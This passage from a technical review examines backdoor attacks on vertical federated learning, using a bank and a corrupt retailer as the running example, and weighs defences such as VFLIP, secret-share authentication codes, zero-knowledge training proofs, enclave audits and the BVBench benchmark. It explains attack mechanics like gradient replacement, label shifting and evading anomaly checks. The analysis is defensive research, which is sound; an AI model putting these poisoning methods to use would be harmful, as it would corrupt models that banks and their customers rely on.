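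Here $V_c$ is the set of clean samples in class $c$. The bank takes the class with the highest count as the attacker's target. It then fine-tunes the top model to classify clean samples correctly whether or not the estimated trigger is added. A penalty keeps the model's internal averages and variances close to those from training.

This is the only defence here that has been tested on gradient replacement, in the version by Liu, Zou and colleagues. The table gives attack success rates with two parties, before and after the repair.

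| Data | Gradient replacement | VILLAIN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.1% → 1.7% | 99.8% → 1.4% |
| NUS-WIDE | 95.9% → 4.9% | 100% → 2.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.2% → 10.8% | 99.9% → 5.7% |
| ImageNette | 93.9% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.0% |

Accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points and sometimes rose. The detection step worked less consistently than the repair. On CINIC-10, its AUC for distinguishing VILLAIN's poisoned samples from clean ones was 54%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, yet the repair still removed most of the backdoor. So fine-tuning on clean data may account for much of the improvement, even when the estimated trigger is poor.

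The clean samples are a weak point because the retailer supplies part of their embeddings. The bank can check the samples' labels, but it cannot confirm that the retailer supplied its part honestly. Zhao and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume clean reference embeddings, and both this defence and VFLIP did much worse in their independent tests.

### Checking embeddings at prediction time

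VFLIP checks whether each party's embedding fits with the others. VILLAIN poisons only the embeddings of real repayers, so during training its trigger appears alongside embeddings from the other parties that are typical of repayers. When the attacker later uses the trigger for a likely defaulter, the other parties' embeddings look like a defaulter's, and the bank can check for this mismatch.

To do so, the bank trains a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in missing parts of its input, on the embeddings from the last training pass. The network learns to reconstruct one party's hidden embedding, sometimes from all the others and sometimes from just one other. The bank then does the following for each new prediction.

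1. For every pair of parties, it predicts party $i$'s embedding from party $j$'s alone and measures the error:

$$s_{j \to i} = \|\hat H^{\,j \to i} - H^i\|$$

2. If the error exceeds party $i$'s usual average by more than about two standard deviations, party $j$'s embedding counts as a vote against party $i$.
3. If more than half as many votes as there are parties go against party $i$, the bank removes its embedding.
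4. The autoencoder reconstructs all the embeddings from those that remain, and the top model uses the reconstructions.

Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP against VILLAIN and the BadVFL attack by Xuan and colleagues. Across 20 tests with one attacker among four participants, VFLIP reduced the average attack success rate from 79% to 7%. Accuracy fell by an average of about 1.5 to 2.8 points, depending on the dataset. With three attackers among eight participants, attack success rates were between 2% and 18%.

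An attacker can also add its trigger to non-target customers during the last pass, so that the autoencoder learns to accept the mismatch. When tested, this raised the success rate only slightly, because the top model also learned from those samples that the trigger doesn't always indicate the target class.

The voting rule can't remove an embedding when the only parties are a bank and a retailer. Removal takes more than $N/2$ votes, where $N$ is the number of parties, but only the other $N-1$ parties can vote against an embedding. With two parties, the retailer's embedding can receive at most one vote and would need two. With four parties, all three others must agree. The autoencoder would still reconstruct the bank's and retailer's embeddings, which may weaken a small trigger.

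*General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also checks samples at prediction time. The method uses two scores based on how strongly a sample activates the target class, and the researchers report high detection accuracy on tabular and image data.

### Gradient replacement and false embeddings

The bank may find little evidence of gradient replacement, because in the simplest version the retailer tampers only with its own updates. FILTER flags samples with unusually low losses, but a marked defaulter whose embedding has moved towards those of repayers still has the label "defaulted", so its loss is high and the filter would treat it as clean. Training on this record could even help the bank, because the second top model would learn to predict the correct label when the trigger is present.

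If the attacker sends random embeddings for marked records instead, SecureSplit would probably discard them as outliers. This wouldn't hurt the attacker, which doesn't want the top model to learn from those records. The gradient the attacker copies comes from a known repayer's genuine embedding, which the filter should keep.

These are deductions, and the successful repairs by Chen, Xiang and colleagues show that the bank has some defence. In the version they tested, marked embeddings arrive in the positions of target-class samples, and they argue that these embeddings keep traces of their true class. A repaired top model can use those traces. If the bank uses a fixed sum instead, it has no top model to repair and would first have to add a trainable layer.

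VFLIP should be better able to catch false embeddings sent at prediction time, whether or not the attacker planted a backdoor first. FILTER, SecureSplit and the repair method only clean up training or its results, so they cannot stop the triggerless attack by Liu, Lou and colleagues, which sends an honestly trained model an embedding typical of the target class. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes two other attacks that can work without poisoning the training data.

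VFLIP can notice such an embedding only if there are at least three parties and their data are closely related, as the two halves of a photograph usually are. If customers' shopping habits are only weakly related to their account histories, then pairing the shopping profile of someone who repays loans with the bank account of someone who defaults will not look suspicious. Cho and colleagues did not test an attack that begins only at prediction time.

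### Checking embeddings the bank cannot read

All these checks use distances, losses or reconstructions that the bank calculates from readable embeddings. In the protocol with the trusted third party, the bank has only ciphertexts, so it cannot run any of the checks as published. Encrypting only the gradients, which also avoids the softmax problem, would let the bank inspect the embeddings.

However, the loss of privacy could be serious. *HFIA* (2025) describes an attack in which a dishonest label holder infers a passive party's sensitive features with up to 99% accuracy, using an auxiliary dataset less than 1% the size of the full data. Alternatively, the third party could decrypt the embeddings and run the checks itself. VFLIP would suit this arrangement because it needs no labels, but the third party would see every embedding instead of only masked gradients.

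To keep the embeddings hidden from everyone, the parties would have to run the checks on encrypted or secret-shared values. Paillier can't square encrypted numbers, so it can't compute distances. Secret sharing can compute them, but every multiplication and every comparison with a threshold requires extra messages.

Running FILTER's first filter under secret sharing would take about 3.3 million multiplications per batch of 256 samples, if each embedding has 100 numbers. The filter compares only embeddings with the same label, but if the bank and the retailer computed only those distances together, the choice of pairs would reveal which customers share a label. They would have to compare all 32,640 pairs in the batch and hide which results count. The second filter would also require training a top model and ranking samples under secret sharing. SecureSplit would be harder still, because UMAP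 has to find each sample's neighbours and then adjust the compressed positions many times.

VFLIP looks like the most practical candidate. With four parties, it needs only five runs of a small network per prediction, which may be acceptable for a loan decision. The parties would also have to train its autoencoder on hidden embeddings. Training took 20 to 50 passes through the data in the published tests.

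The papers on FILTER, SecureSplit, VFLIP and Universal Backdoor Defense do not describe a cryptographic version of these defences, and neither does the review of defences by Zhao and colleagues. The review assumes that the active party can inspect and store every embedding. It covers only backdoor research on neural networks, so a cryptographic prototype may exist elsewhere.

Even if the values were hidden, the retailer could tamper with the anomaly check because it would take part in the computation. Ordinary secret shares are as malleable as Paillier ciphertexts. If the bank and the retailer hold two numbers that add up to the retailer's anomaly score, the retailer can lower the score by 10 by subtracting 10 from its own number. The parties would need a protocol that detects altered shares, but this would not prove that the retailer computed its original embedding from real customer data.

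## Can cryptographic proofs or secure hardware stop altered messages?

Cryptographic proofs can expose a copied or altered gradient if they cover every step of the retailer's training, but they slow training considerably and cannot show that the retailer's data are genuine. Secure hardware adds less overhead, but the auditing system that researchers have built for vertical learning checks only predictions and assumes that training was honest.

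Homomorphic encryption keeps messages secret. Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware add integrity, the assurance that nobody has altered a message or skipped part of a computation. Some systems use a filter instead. *Secure weighted aggregation for VFL with malicious passive parties* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a distance limit on embeddings with masking and encryption, but an embedding within the limit can still be false.

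### Authentication codes on secret shares

A message authentication code is a tag that nobody can compute for a new value without a secret key. SPDZ, a protocol for secure multi-party computation, attaches one to every secret-shared number. The tag for a number $a$ is $\delta = a\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the key. Each participant $i$ holds only random shares $a_i$, $\delta_i$ and $\Delta_i$, so no one knows the key. When the participants reveal $a$, they check that

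$$\sum_i (\delta_i - a\,\Delta_i) = 0$$

Suppose the bank and the retailer hold 5,281 and −5,274 as shares of the number 7. The key is 11, split into 4 and 7, and the tag is the number times the key, 77, split into 100 and −23. If the retailer secretly subtracts 10 from its share of the number, the revealed value is −3. The bank then computes 100 + 3 × 4 = 112 and the retailer computes −23 + 3 × 7 = −2. These add up to 110 instead of 0, which exposes the change. To hide it, the retailer would have to lower its share of the tag by exactly 10 times the key, and a real key is too large to guess.

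If the parties kept the gradients in this form, label shifting and copying would both fail in the same way. To copy, the retailer could replace its share of a defaulter's gradient with its share of a repayer's, but the bank would still use its own share of the defaulter's, and the two shares would not combine into either gradient. With Paillier, the retailer holds the entire ciphertext, so it can carry out either attack alone.

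This protection requires running the retailer's bottom model under secret sharing too, which is slow. Jin, Rachuri and colleagues (2026), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, avoid this slowdown by letting each data holder run its local model in plaintext while three servers compute the rest on secret shares. They say stronger building blocks would protect the system against servers that break the protocol. But they assume the data holders follow the protocol, and a dishonest retailer could still update its plaintext model with any gradient it chose.

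### Commitments and proofs in Pivot

*Privacy Preserving Vertical Federated Learning for Tree-based Models* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes Pivot, a system for decision trees that combines Paillier encryption with secret sharing. Each participant holds part of the private key, and decryption requires every participant. The basic system assumes that everyone follows the protocol, and an extension deals with participants who do not.

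In the extension, participants first commit to their data, which fixes each value without revealing it. A Paillier ciphertext serves as the commitment because it can decrypt to only one number. For every possible split in the tree, such as monthly spending below 200, the retailer encrypts and broadcasts a list of ones and zeros that records which customers fall on each side. The bank does the same for its labels.

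Each participant then proves that it carries out every step correctly on the committed data. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Pivot uses three kinds:

- A proof of plaintext knowledge shows that the participant knows the number inside a ciphertext.
- A proof of plaintext-ciphertext multiplication takes encryptions of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and shows that the participant knows $a$ and that $c = ab$. The participant doesn't need to know $b$.
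- A proof of a homomorphic dot product does the same for lists, and shows that $c = \sum_i a_i b_i$.

We can demonstrate a proof of plaintext knowledge with the toy Paillier key from earlier. Suppose the retailer has published 683, which encrypts 3 with the random factor 2.

1. The retailer picks another random number, 4, encrypts it with the random factor 3, and sends the result, 1,062.
2. The bank replies with a random challenge, say 2.
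3. The retailer answers with 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 and a combined random factor, 3 × 2² = 12.
4. The bank encrypts 10 with the factor 12 and gets 493. It then checks that 1,062 × 683² also leaves 493 when divided by 1,225.

The bank sees the 10 but cannot work out the 3, because it doesn't know the 4. A retailer that did not know its own plaintext could prepare an answer to at most one challenge, and a real protocol chooses from an enormous number of possible challenges.

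The retailer could report false totals in SecureBoost, but Pivot's dot-product proof prevents this. Suppose the retailer's committed list for four customers is (1, 0, 1, 1), and the bank's encrypted list of defaulters is (0, 1, 1, 0). The correct total is an encryption of 1. The retailer can compute this ciphertext but cannot decrypt it. If it sends an encryption of 3 instead, it cannot produce a valid proof. The participants then convert the totals into secret shares with authentication codes and choose the best split. If any check fails, they abort.

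Similar proofs cover predictions. The participants pass around an encrypted list with one entry for each leaf of the tree, and each participant multiplies the entries by its committed ones and zeros. They then check that the list adds up to 1, to confirm that exactly one path through the tree remains.

Wu and colleagues measured only the version without proofs. With 200,000 samples, training took 35 minutes when the participants revealed the finished tree and about 12 hours when they hid parts of it. Training without privacy protection took less than a minute.

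### Proving a neural-network update

Wu and colleagues sketch how to adapt Pivot to logistic regression and say that neural networks would also work, but they do not spell out the proofs for either. In the neural-network protocol with the trusted third party, the retailer would have to prove five things for each batch:

1. Each embedding is the output of its committed bottom model on the committed features of the customer in that position.
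2. The derivatives it uses come from the same model and features.
3. Its encrypted local gradient is the dot product of those derivatives and the ciphertexts that the bank sent, in the right order.
4. It knows the mask it added, and it subtracts the same mask after decryption.
5. Its new parameters are the old ones minus the step size times the decrypted gradient.

The third proof exposes a copied ciphertext. In the earlier two-customer batch, the defaulter's feature value is 2 and the repayer's is 1. Ignoring the averaging, an honest retailer multiplies the two encrypted gradients by 2 and 1. If the retailer uses the repayer's ciphertext for both customers and amplifies the copy by 10, the result is the same as multiplying the defaulter's gradient by 0 and the repayer's by 21. The retailer could truthfully prove that it knows the numbers 0 and 21. But those numbers would not match the committed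 derivatives, and the bank has its own record of which ciphertext it sent for each customer.

In the 2021 version of the attack, the retailer also sends the defaulter's embedding in the repayer's position, which the first proof would expose. Label shifting is easier to hide because the retailer knows the constants it wants to add. It could leave the ciphertexts unchanged and subtract a mask slightly different from the one it added, so the fourth proof has to cover the mask both before and after decryption. The fifth proof prevents the retailer from following the protocol for the encrypted gradient and then ignoring the result.

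Logistic regression is simpler because the derivatives are just the features, so one commitment lasts for all of training. In a neural network, the derivatives change at every step, so the retailer has to commit to them and prove them again each time.

Even the third proof alone would be slow. With standard Paillier proofs, each product requires at least one exponentiation with a random exponent about as long as the key. Assuming each of 16 processor cores can do 200 of these a second, proving the 1.4 billion products in one ResNet18 training step would take about five days, compared with the earlier estimate of two and a half hours to compute them. Batching the proofs could reduce this time. The bottom model also contains nonlinear functions, which the three Pivot proofs do not cover. These functions need a general-purpose proof system, which rewrites the whole computation as equations.

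Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ZKSL*, built such a system for vertical neural networks, without homomorphic encryption. Each party commits to its data and weights. A passive party proves that its embeddings come from its committed data and weights, the active party proves its gradient and its own update, and the passive party then proves that it applied the gradient it received. Gradient replacement should fail at this last proof. VILLAIN's label search should fail at the embedding proof, because the attacker sends a known repayer's embedding on behalf of other customers. Both conclusions are deductions, and they hold only if each batch is tied to the commitments made before training and to the right customers.

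The table gives the passive party's time per training round, when it generates the proofs for different layers in parallel.

| Model | Ordinary computation | Proofs without graphics processors | Proofs with graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.02 s | 6.6 s | 1.0 s |
| AlexNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.16 s | 73.1 s | 8.6 s |
| VGG11 (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 63.6 s | 7.1 s |

Checking a proof takes only a few milliseconds, and training can continue while a party generates its proofs, as long as everyone can return to an earlier round if a proof fails. But in a test on a single machine without graphics processors, proving a batch of only eight images of digits with LeNet took 49 seconds. At that speed, proving one pass through the 60,000 training images would take more than four days.

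The retailer can also read the gradients in ZKSL, so a fixed top model would reveal the labels through the sign rule. Zheng and colleagues leave such leaks to other defences. They compare their system with an earlier one from *RoPA*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. The earlier system uses secret-shared proofs to catch poisoned embeddings but does not verify model updates from end to end. It would probably miss the simplest form of gradient replacement, because the embeddings in that attack are genuine outputs of the retailer's model.

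According to Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), existing proofs of training require computation proportional to the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead certifies the outcome of training, and generates a proof for a large language model in 41 to 59 seconds. Kaizen, an earlier system, takes 882 seconds to prove each training step of a much smaller network. Certifying the outcome would help the bank only if the certificate ruled out a backdoor.

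An auditor could also repeat the retailer's training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) takes this approach and reports about six seconds per step, roughly 220 times faster than a comparable zero-knowledge proof. But the auditor has to see the training data, which the retailer wants to keep private.

### Authenticators and verifiable encryption

Homomorphic authenticators are signatures that anyone can combine, so that several parties' signatures on their own numbers become a valid signature on the sum. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) applies them to horizontal federated learning. Each client signs and masks its model update, the server adds up the updates and combines the signatures, and every client can check the total. This catches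 a server that alters the total, but not a client that signs a poisoned update. RiseFL, from *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023), checks clients' updates, but it is also for horizontal learning.

In a vertical version, the bank could sign each encrypted gradient. Ignoring the mask, this would block label shifting, because the bank never signed the added constants. It would not necessarily block gradient replacement, because multiplying the two gradients by 0 and 21 also produces a combination of signed values. The verifier would have to know the correct multipliers to reject the replacement. These depend on the retailer's private features, so the retailer would still need a zero-knowledge proof.

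Verifiable homomorphic encryption aims to let the key holder check that the right computation was performed on the ciphertexts. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) warns that methods that rely on the encryption's own secrecy for this check tend to assume weak attackers. *Ciphertext-Native Watermarking for RLWE-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) says that existing proofs focus on whether the result is correct and do not track where intermediate ciphertexts came from. It proposes embedding a watermark in the ciphertext, but for RLWE-based schemes, which are a different family from Paillier. A watermark that identified only the bank would not expose gradient replacement, because the copied ciphertext also comes from the bank. The watermark would have to identify the customer and remain detectable after averaging.

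### Auditing predictions with trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor. The machine's owner cannot read or change what runs inside, and an outside party can verify which program is running. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents VeFIA, a system that uses an enclave on the passive party's machine to audit that party's predictions. With the retailer as the passive party, VeFIA works as follows.

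1. Before the parties match their customers, the enclave computes a hash of the retailer's data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the records.
2. After training, the bank tests the model's accuracy, and the enclave stores a hash of the approved weights.
3. When the bank requests predictions, the retailer computes all the embeddings on its ordinary hardware.
4. The bank secretly sends the enclave a random selection of the same customer IDs. The enclave checks the hashes and runs the first layers of the bottom model, and an outside coordinator runs the rest.
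5. The bank compares these results with the retailer's embeddings.

If the retailer alters a share $K$ of $N$ predictions and the bank audits a share $W$, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - \binom{N-KN}{WN} \Big/ \binom{N}{WN}$$

Huang and colleagues report a 99.99% chance of detection once the retailer alters more than 5.4% of predictions. This 5.4% threshold is an average from experiments on four very different datasets, and the formula gives a higher average of 7.0%. The last column of the table applies the formula to a retailer that alters only ten predictions.

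| Data | Share audited | Share altered for 99.99% detection, by formula | Chance of catching ten altered predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 34.4% | 0.11% | 98.5% |
| Credit card fraud | 39.6% | 0.01% | 99.4% |
| Medical images | 0.42% | 11.7% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.35% | 16.2% | 3.4% |

The bank audits only as many predictions as the enclave can process while the retailer's faster hardware handles the full set. The two running times differed by 0.56% on average, so the audit adds almost no delay. It is effective for small models on tabular data, but a retailer that used a large network could probably help ten accomplices unnoticed. Training the model to reveal less to the coordinator lowered accuracy by about half a point.

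VeFIA should catch the false embeddings of the triggerless attack if the bank audits an affected customer. It would not stop gradient replacement, because Huang and colleagues assume the retailer trains honestly. A backdoored model would pass the accuracy test, and the enclave would record its weights as the approved ones.

Running all the retailer's training inside an enclave could prevent this without zero-knowledge proofs, since the retailer could not change how the program used each gradient. But enclaves can be six or seven times slower than ordinary hardware. Wu and colleagues object that secure hardware requires trust in its manufacturer and is vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from traces such as timing or power use. Huang and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks and assume that the coordinator does not cooperate with the retailer.

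### Correct computation on dishonest data

Neither proofs nor enclaves prevent a party from poisoning its data beforehand. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), a training proof establishes that the new model was produced by running the declared procedure on the committed data. If the retailer poisons its features before committing to them, every later proof will still be valid. Zheng and colleagues therefore assume that some outside process guarantees the data.

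Huang and colleagues argue that the retailer cannot usefully tamper with its data before the enclave records the hash, because the retailer doesn't yet know which customers the bank will use and the bank would reject an inaccurate model. This argument is weak against backdoors, because a backdoor need not make the model inaccurate.

Proofs would still make the attack harder. They would limit the retailer to clean-label poisoning, with the trigger on repayers' records. The retailer would have to identify those repayers before committing to its data. One known repayer is enough to start gradient replacement, but poisoning 1% of a dataset the size of MNIST would require 600 known repayers. The retailer could collect these labels from its batch averages during one training run, then commit to poisoned features before the next.

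An outside organisation could sign each record when it is created, and the retailer could then prove that it used only signed records. However, the retailer itself usually creates purchase records, although a card company could confirm some of the payments. Even genuine records can carry a trigger, because the retailer's accomplices can buy the items that form it.

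## How well do the attacks and defences work under realistic conditions?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly reported a backdoor in a working vertical federated learning system. This is only weak evidence that the systems are safe, because few are in use, a bank has little reason to publicise an attack, and a loan approved through a backdoor looks like any other bad loan. Evidence about the practical risk therefore comes from experiments, mostly by researchers testing their own attack or defence on networks, settings and data they chose themselves.

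In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues published BVBench, a benchmark that applies the same tests to nine attacks and eight defences. They argue that most published results do not hold up under realistic conditions, partly because the attackers in those studies know more than real attackers would.

### Can a passive party know any labels?

Every attack in BVBench requires some knowledge of the task. Most need at least one sample that the attacker knows belongs to the target class. Others need labelled samples of every class, or the trained model's output probabilities. Zhao and colleagues doubt that a passive party would have any of this, because the active party does not have to disclose it. Under their "practical threat model", the attacker can do anything a passive party can do but knows nothing about the task, not even the number of classes. They conclude that no existing attack is feasible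 under this threat model.

That conclusion follows from how the attacker is defined. For their main comparison, Zhao and colleagues had to give each attack the knowledge it requires, so the success rates they report are for attackers that do know some labels.

Liu, Lou and colleagues instead assume that an attacker can buy or otherwise obtain a few labelled samples. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, which has the same first author, assumes that the attacker also knows what the classes are. Neither paper supports these assumptions with evidence from real contracts.

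Whether an attacker can get a sample with a known label probably depends on the task. If a bank asks a retailer for borrowers' shopping records, the retailer can guess what the model will predict. European data protection law also requires a specified purpose for using personal data, so the contract would probably mention credit scoring. An accomplice could then supply the known sample. Zhao and colleagues use the example of a wearable-device company that helps an insurer assess risk. That company could also guess the general purpose, but might not know how many risk bands the insurer uses or which band an accomplice is in.

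Their proposed workflow for a realistic attack also weakens their case, because the attacker has to test its triggers on the deployed model and observe the response. An attacker that can see the bank's decisions at that stage could often have learned a few outcomes before training, from customers who already had loans.

### Getting from a few labels to many

Knowing one repayer is much easier than finding the hundreds that some attacks need to poison. He and Chang (2025) say in *HASSLE* that imprecise label inference limits earlier attacks, though they were introducing a rival attack.

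Zhao and colleagues tested LFBA, an attack by Shen and colleagues that groups samples by their gradients. On the Vehicle dataset, reducing label quality by 20% cut the attack success rate by more than 25%. On satellite images, the attack failed even with perfect labels.

The relabelling tests in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks* suggest that label inference is unreliable more generally. When one test changed the MNIST task from recognising the ten digits to telling odd from even, the reported accuracy of an attack that fine-tunes the bottom model with a few labels fell from 93.9% to 18.7%.

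Most of that fall comes from the scoring. Because guessing is easier on the new task, the paper divides the accuracy by 50% and multiplies it by 10%, so even a perfect attack would score only 20%. Without this adjustment, the accuracy is about 93%, almost the same as before. A clustering attack on the same task got about 85% of the labels right. The argument has better support on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the clustering attack did no better than guessing on two of the three new tasks.

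### The benchmark

Zhao and colleagues included CIFAR-10 for comparison with earlier work, although two organisations would not normally each hold part of the same photograph. The other five datasets, none of which comes from finance, can be divided more naturally, for example by sensor or type of data.

| Dataset | Contents | Parties | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 2 | 10 |
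| Satellite | Satellite images | 16 | 4 |
| KUHAR | Motion-sensor readings | 2 | 18 |
| PTB-XL | Heart recordings and patient data | 3 | 5 |
| Vehicle | Sensor readings of passing vehicles | 2 | 3 |
| NUS-WIDE | Image and text features | 5 | 2 |

Every model has a trainable two-layer top model and trains for 50 passes over the data with the same optimiser and step size. Zhao and colleagues wrote some of the attacks and defences from scratch, and contacted the original researchers when they could not reproduce a published result. They took each method's settings from its original paper or tuned them on CIFAR-10, then kept them for the other datasets. This makes the comparison fair, but it may underestimate an attacker who tunes the attack on data similar to the bank's.

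### How often the attacks succeed

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The first row is the score of an attack with no control over the predicted class, which is 100 divided by the number of classes. BackSplitVFL is the benchmark's name for He and colleagues' embedding attack. The LMP and PMP attacks also manipulate embeddings.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
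|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 10 | 25 | 6 | 20 | 33 | 50 |
| BackSplitVFL | 88 | 100 | 72 | 99 | 88 | 82 |
| LMP | 92 | 69 | 36 | 58 | 96 | 100 |
| PMP | 50 | 30 | 42 | 33 | 91 | 94 |
| BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) | 57 | 26 | 7 | 74 | 93 | 99 |
| HijackVFL | 64 | 39 | 8 | 29 | 90 | 96 |
| LFBA | 26 | 21 | 8 | 78 | 95 | 98 |
| BAEVFL | 68 | 28 | 6 | 28 | 33 | 70 |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 15 | 8 | 5 | 20 | 37 | 50 |
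| VILLAIN | 10 | 15 | 0 | 26 | 41 | 55 |

VILLAIN's 10% success rate on CIFAR-10 is no better than having no backdoor, although Bai and colleagues had reported 98.7%. The original experiments used a different optimiser, a different bottom model and a deeper top model, and Zhao and colleagues found that even small changes of this kind can determine whether an attack works. VILLAIN did much better in a two-party test by Liu, Lou and colleagues, where it succeeded on 98.7% of the manipulated samples on MNIST and on all of them on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. On KUHAR, VILLAIN also lowered main task accuracy from 63% to 12%, which would make the model too inaccurate for any active party to deploy.

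Xuan and colleagues' BadVFL varied most between datasets, scoring 6.8% on KUHAR and 99.2% on NUS-WIDE. The datasets' different numbers of classes do not explain the gap, since the results are still about 1 and 98 on a scale from 0 for no control to 100 for complete control.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no attack is strong on every dataset and that earlier work overstated the danger, but their table is more worrying. BackSplitVFL's lowest score was 72%, on a task with 18 classes. Six of the nine attacks scored at least 82% on NUS-WIDE, which has two classes, like the bank's loan model. Samples already in the target class count towards the score, so an attack that scored 82% redirected at least 64% of the others. For LMP, the best attack, that share is over 99%.

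The attacks also tend to work best when the target is the largest class. When Zhao and colleagues repeated each attack on Satellite with different targets, almost all the attacks did best on the majority class. When BackSplitVFL was used to plant a trigger for every class at once, it succeeded 100% of the time on the majority class and failed completely on the others. This would not hinder a corrupt retailer, because its target class is "repaid" and most borrowers repay.

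Some attacks are unstable. On Vehicle, BAEVFL's success rate fell from 100% to 0% within two passes through the data and was back at 100% two passes later. A trigger with no effect would score above 0%, because samples already in the target class would mostly stay there. The trigger may therefore have pushed every sample into one class, but not reliably the class the attacker wanted. That would also explain the average success rate of 33% across three possible targets. An attacker cannot easily control when the bank stops training, so it could not rely on such an attack working in the final model.

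When more parties take part, each supplies a smaller share of the top model's input. On Satellite, attacks that put the trigger in the embedding generally did better than those that put it in the raw features, whether the attacker supplied half of the input or a sixteenth. On NUS-WIDE, two attackers made each other's attacks more effective when they had the same target and less effective when their targets differed.

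### Effective attacks are easy to see

Zhao and colleagues also checked how unusual the malicious embeddings look. For each embedding, they take the largest absolute entry and find the share $F$ of that party's training embeddings whose largest entry is no bigger. The stealthiness score is

$$S = \min\big(1,\ 2(1-F)\big)$$

An embedding of average size scores 1, and one larger than 99% of the training embeddings scores at most 0.02. The score separated effective attacks from clean data almost perfectly, with an AUC close to 1.0. For attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time, the AUC was only 0.6 to 0.7, where 0.5 would mean no separation. The check works nearly as well without labels, so the bank could run it on new applicants.

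A detector with an AUC close to 1.0 can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the bank flags every embedding that scores higher than 99% of honest ones, and 10 of 10,000 applicants use a trigger. The check might catch all ten, but it would also flag about 100 honest applicants.

The result also applies only to attackers that make little effort to evade this measure. Liu, Lou and colleagues tried a similar check against their triggerless attack, with four passive parties. The active party recorded the length of the longest embedding each party sent after training had settled, then replaced any longer embedding at prediction time. This lowered the attack's success rate from 94% to 0.1% on MNIST and from 85% to 36% on CIFAR-10, but only from 89% to 63% on CINIC-10, where honest embeddings vary more in length. An attacker with fewer honest parties to outweigh could amplify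 its embedding less, which would make it even harder to catch. BVBench does not include the triggerless attack or *Silent Poisoning*, which is designed to keep its embeddings statistically ordinary.

### What the defences achieve

Zhao and colleagues say a defence should preserve main task accuracy, lower the attack success rate, and restore the correct prediction for attacked samples. They measure the last goal, utility recovery, as accuracy on samples that carry the trigger. In a model with many classes, the bank may stop a defaulter from being classed as "repaid" but still get a wrong prediction.

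The table gives averages over all nine attacks, in per cent. UBD is Universal Backdoor Defense, which repairs the top model, and GBD is the prediction-time detector by Yuan and colleagues. VFLMonitor compares the most likely classes according to each party, and embedding normalisation puts all embeddings on a common scale.

| Defence | KUHAR: accuracy | KUHAR: attack success | KUHAR: recovery | NUS-WIDE: accuracy | NUS-WIDE: attack success | NUS-WIDE: recovery |
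|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 20.5 | 27.2 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 49.4 |
| VFLIP | 0.3 | 6.2 | 0.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| VFLMonitor | 26.2 | 7.1 | 16.2 | 76.7 | 60.1 | 73.2 |
| UBD | 50.6 | 21.5 | 28.5 | 76.9 | 72.5 | 59.0 |
| GBD | 60.0 | 15.2 | 26.0 | 74.0 | 71.8 | 47.9 |
| Gradient noise | 40.9 | 15.7 | 22.2 | 75.9 | 54.4 | 71.6 |
| Embedding normalisation | 57.5 | 13.6 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 54.0 | 68.3 |

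VFLIP cut the attack success rate on KUHAR from 20% to 6%, but main task accuracy fell from 63% to 0.3%. The model seems to give every sample the same answer. On NUS-WIDE, accuracy under VFLIP is identical with and without the trigger, and the attack success rate is exactly 50%. On Satellite, VFLIP nearly eliminated attacks aimed at the three smaller classes but made attacks on the majority class more successful, as would happen if the model always predicted that class.

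Cho and colleagues reported average losses of less than three points for VFLIP, so the collapse probably has to do with the settings carried over from CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues kept those settings because a defender cannot tune against an unknown attack. But the bank has labels and can measure accuracy on ordinary customers, so it would notice the collapse before using the model and could adjust the defence or switch it off.

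UBD did little on most of the datasets, although in its own tests it had cut attack success rates from over 90% to a few per cent. It assumes a single target class and relies on clean reference embeddings. GBD offered one of the better compromises. On Vehicle, it reduced attack success from 74% to 38%, close to the 33% of an attack with no control, and lowered accuracy by less than three points. Recovery was only 32%, but low recovery matters less for a detector, since a bank can send a flagged application to a loan officer.

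No defence met all three goals across the datasets, though gradient noise and embedding normalisation came fairly close on NUS-WIDE. Those results are averages that include three attacks that were weak on NUS-WIDE even without a defence, so a bank facing the strongest attack might see worse results. Most defences also gave little protection against colluding attackers.

### What carries over to encrypted training

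BVBench does not encrypt training, so the active party can read and store every embedding, and the passive parties can read their gradients. Its nine attacks include BAEVFL but not gradient replacement. BAEVFL's original paper presents it as an attack on encrypted systems, but Zhao and colleagues ran it without encryption. The following conclusions are therefore deductions.

The results for BackSplitVFL, the most consistent attack in the BVBench benchmark, should still apply if the bank encrypts only the gradients. If the parties encrypt the embeddings too, the bank may have to use a simpler top model, and BVBench has no results for that case.

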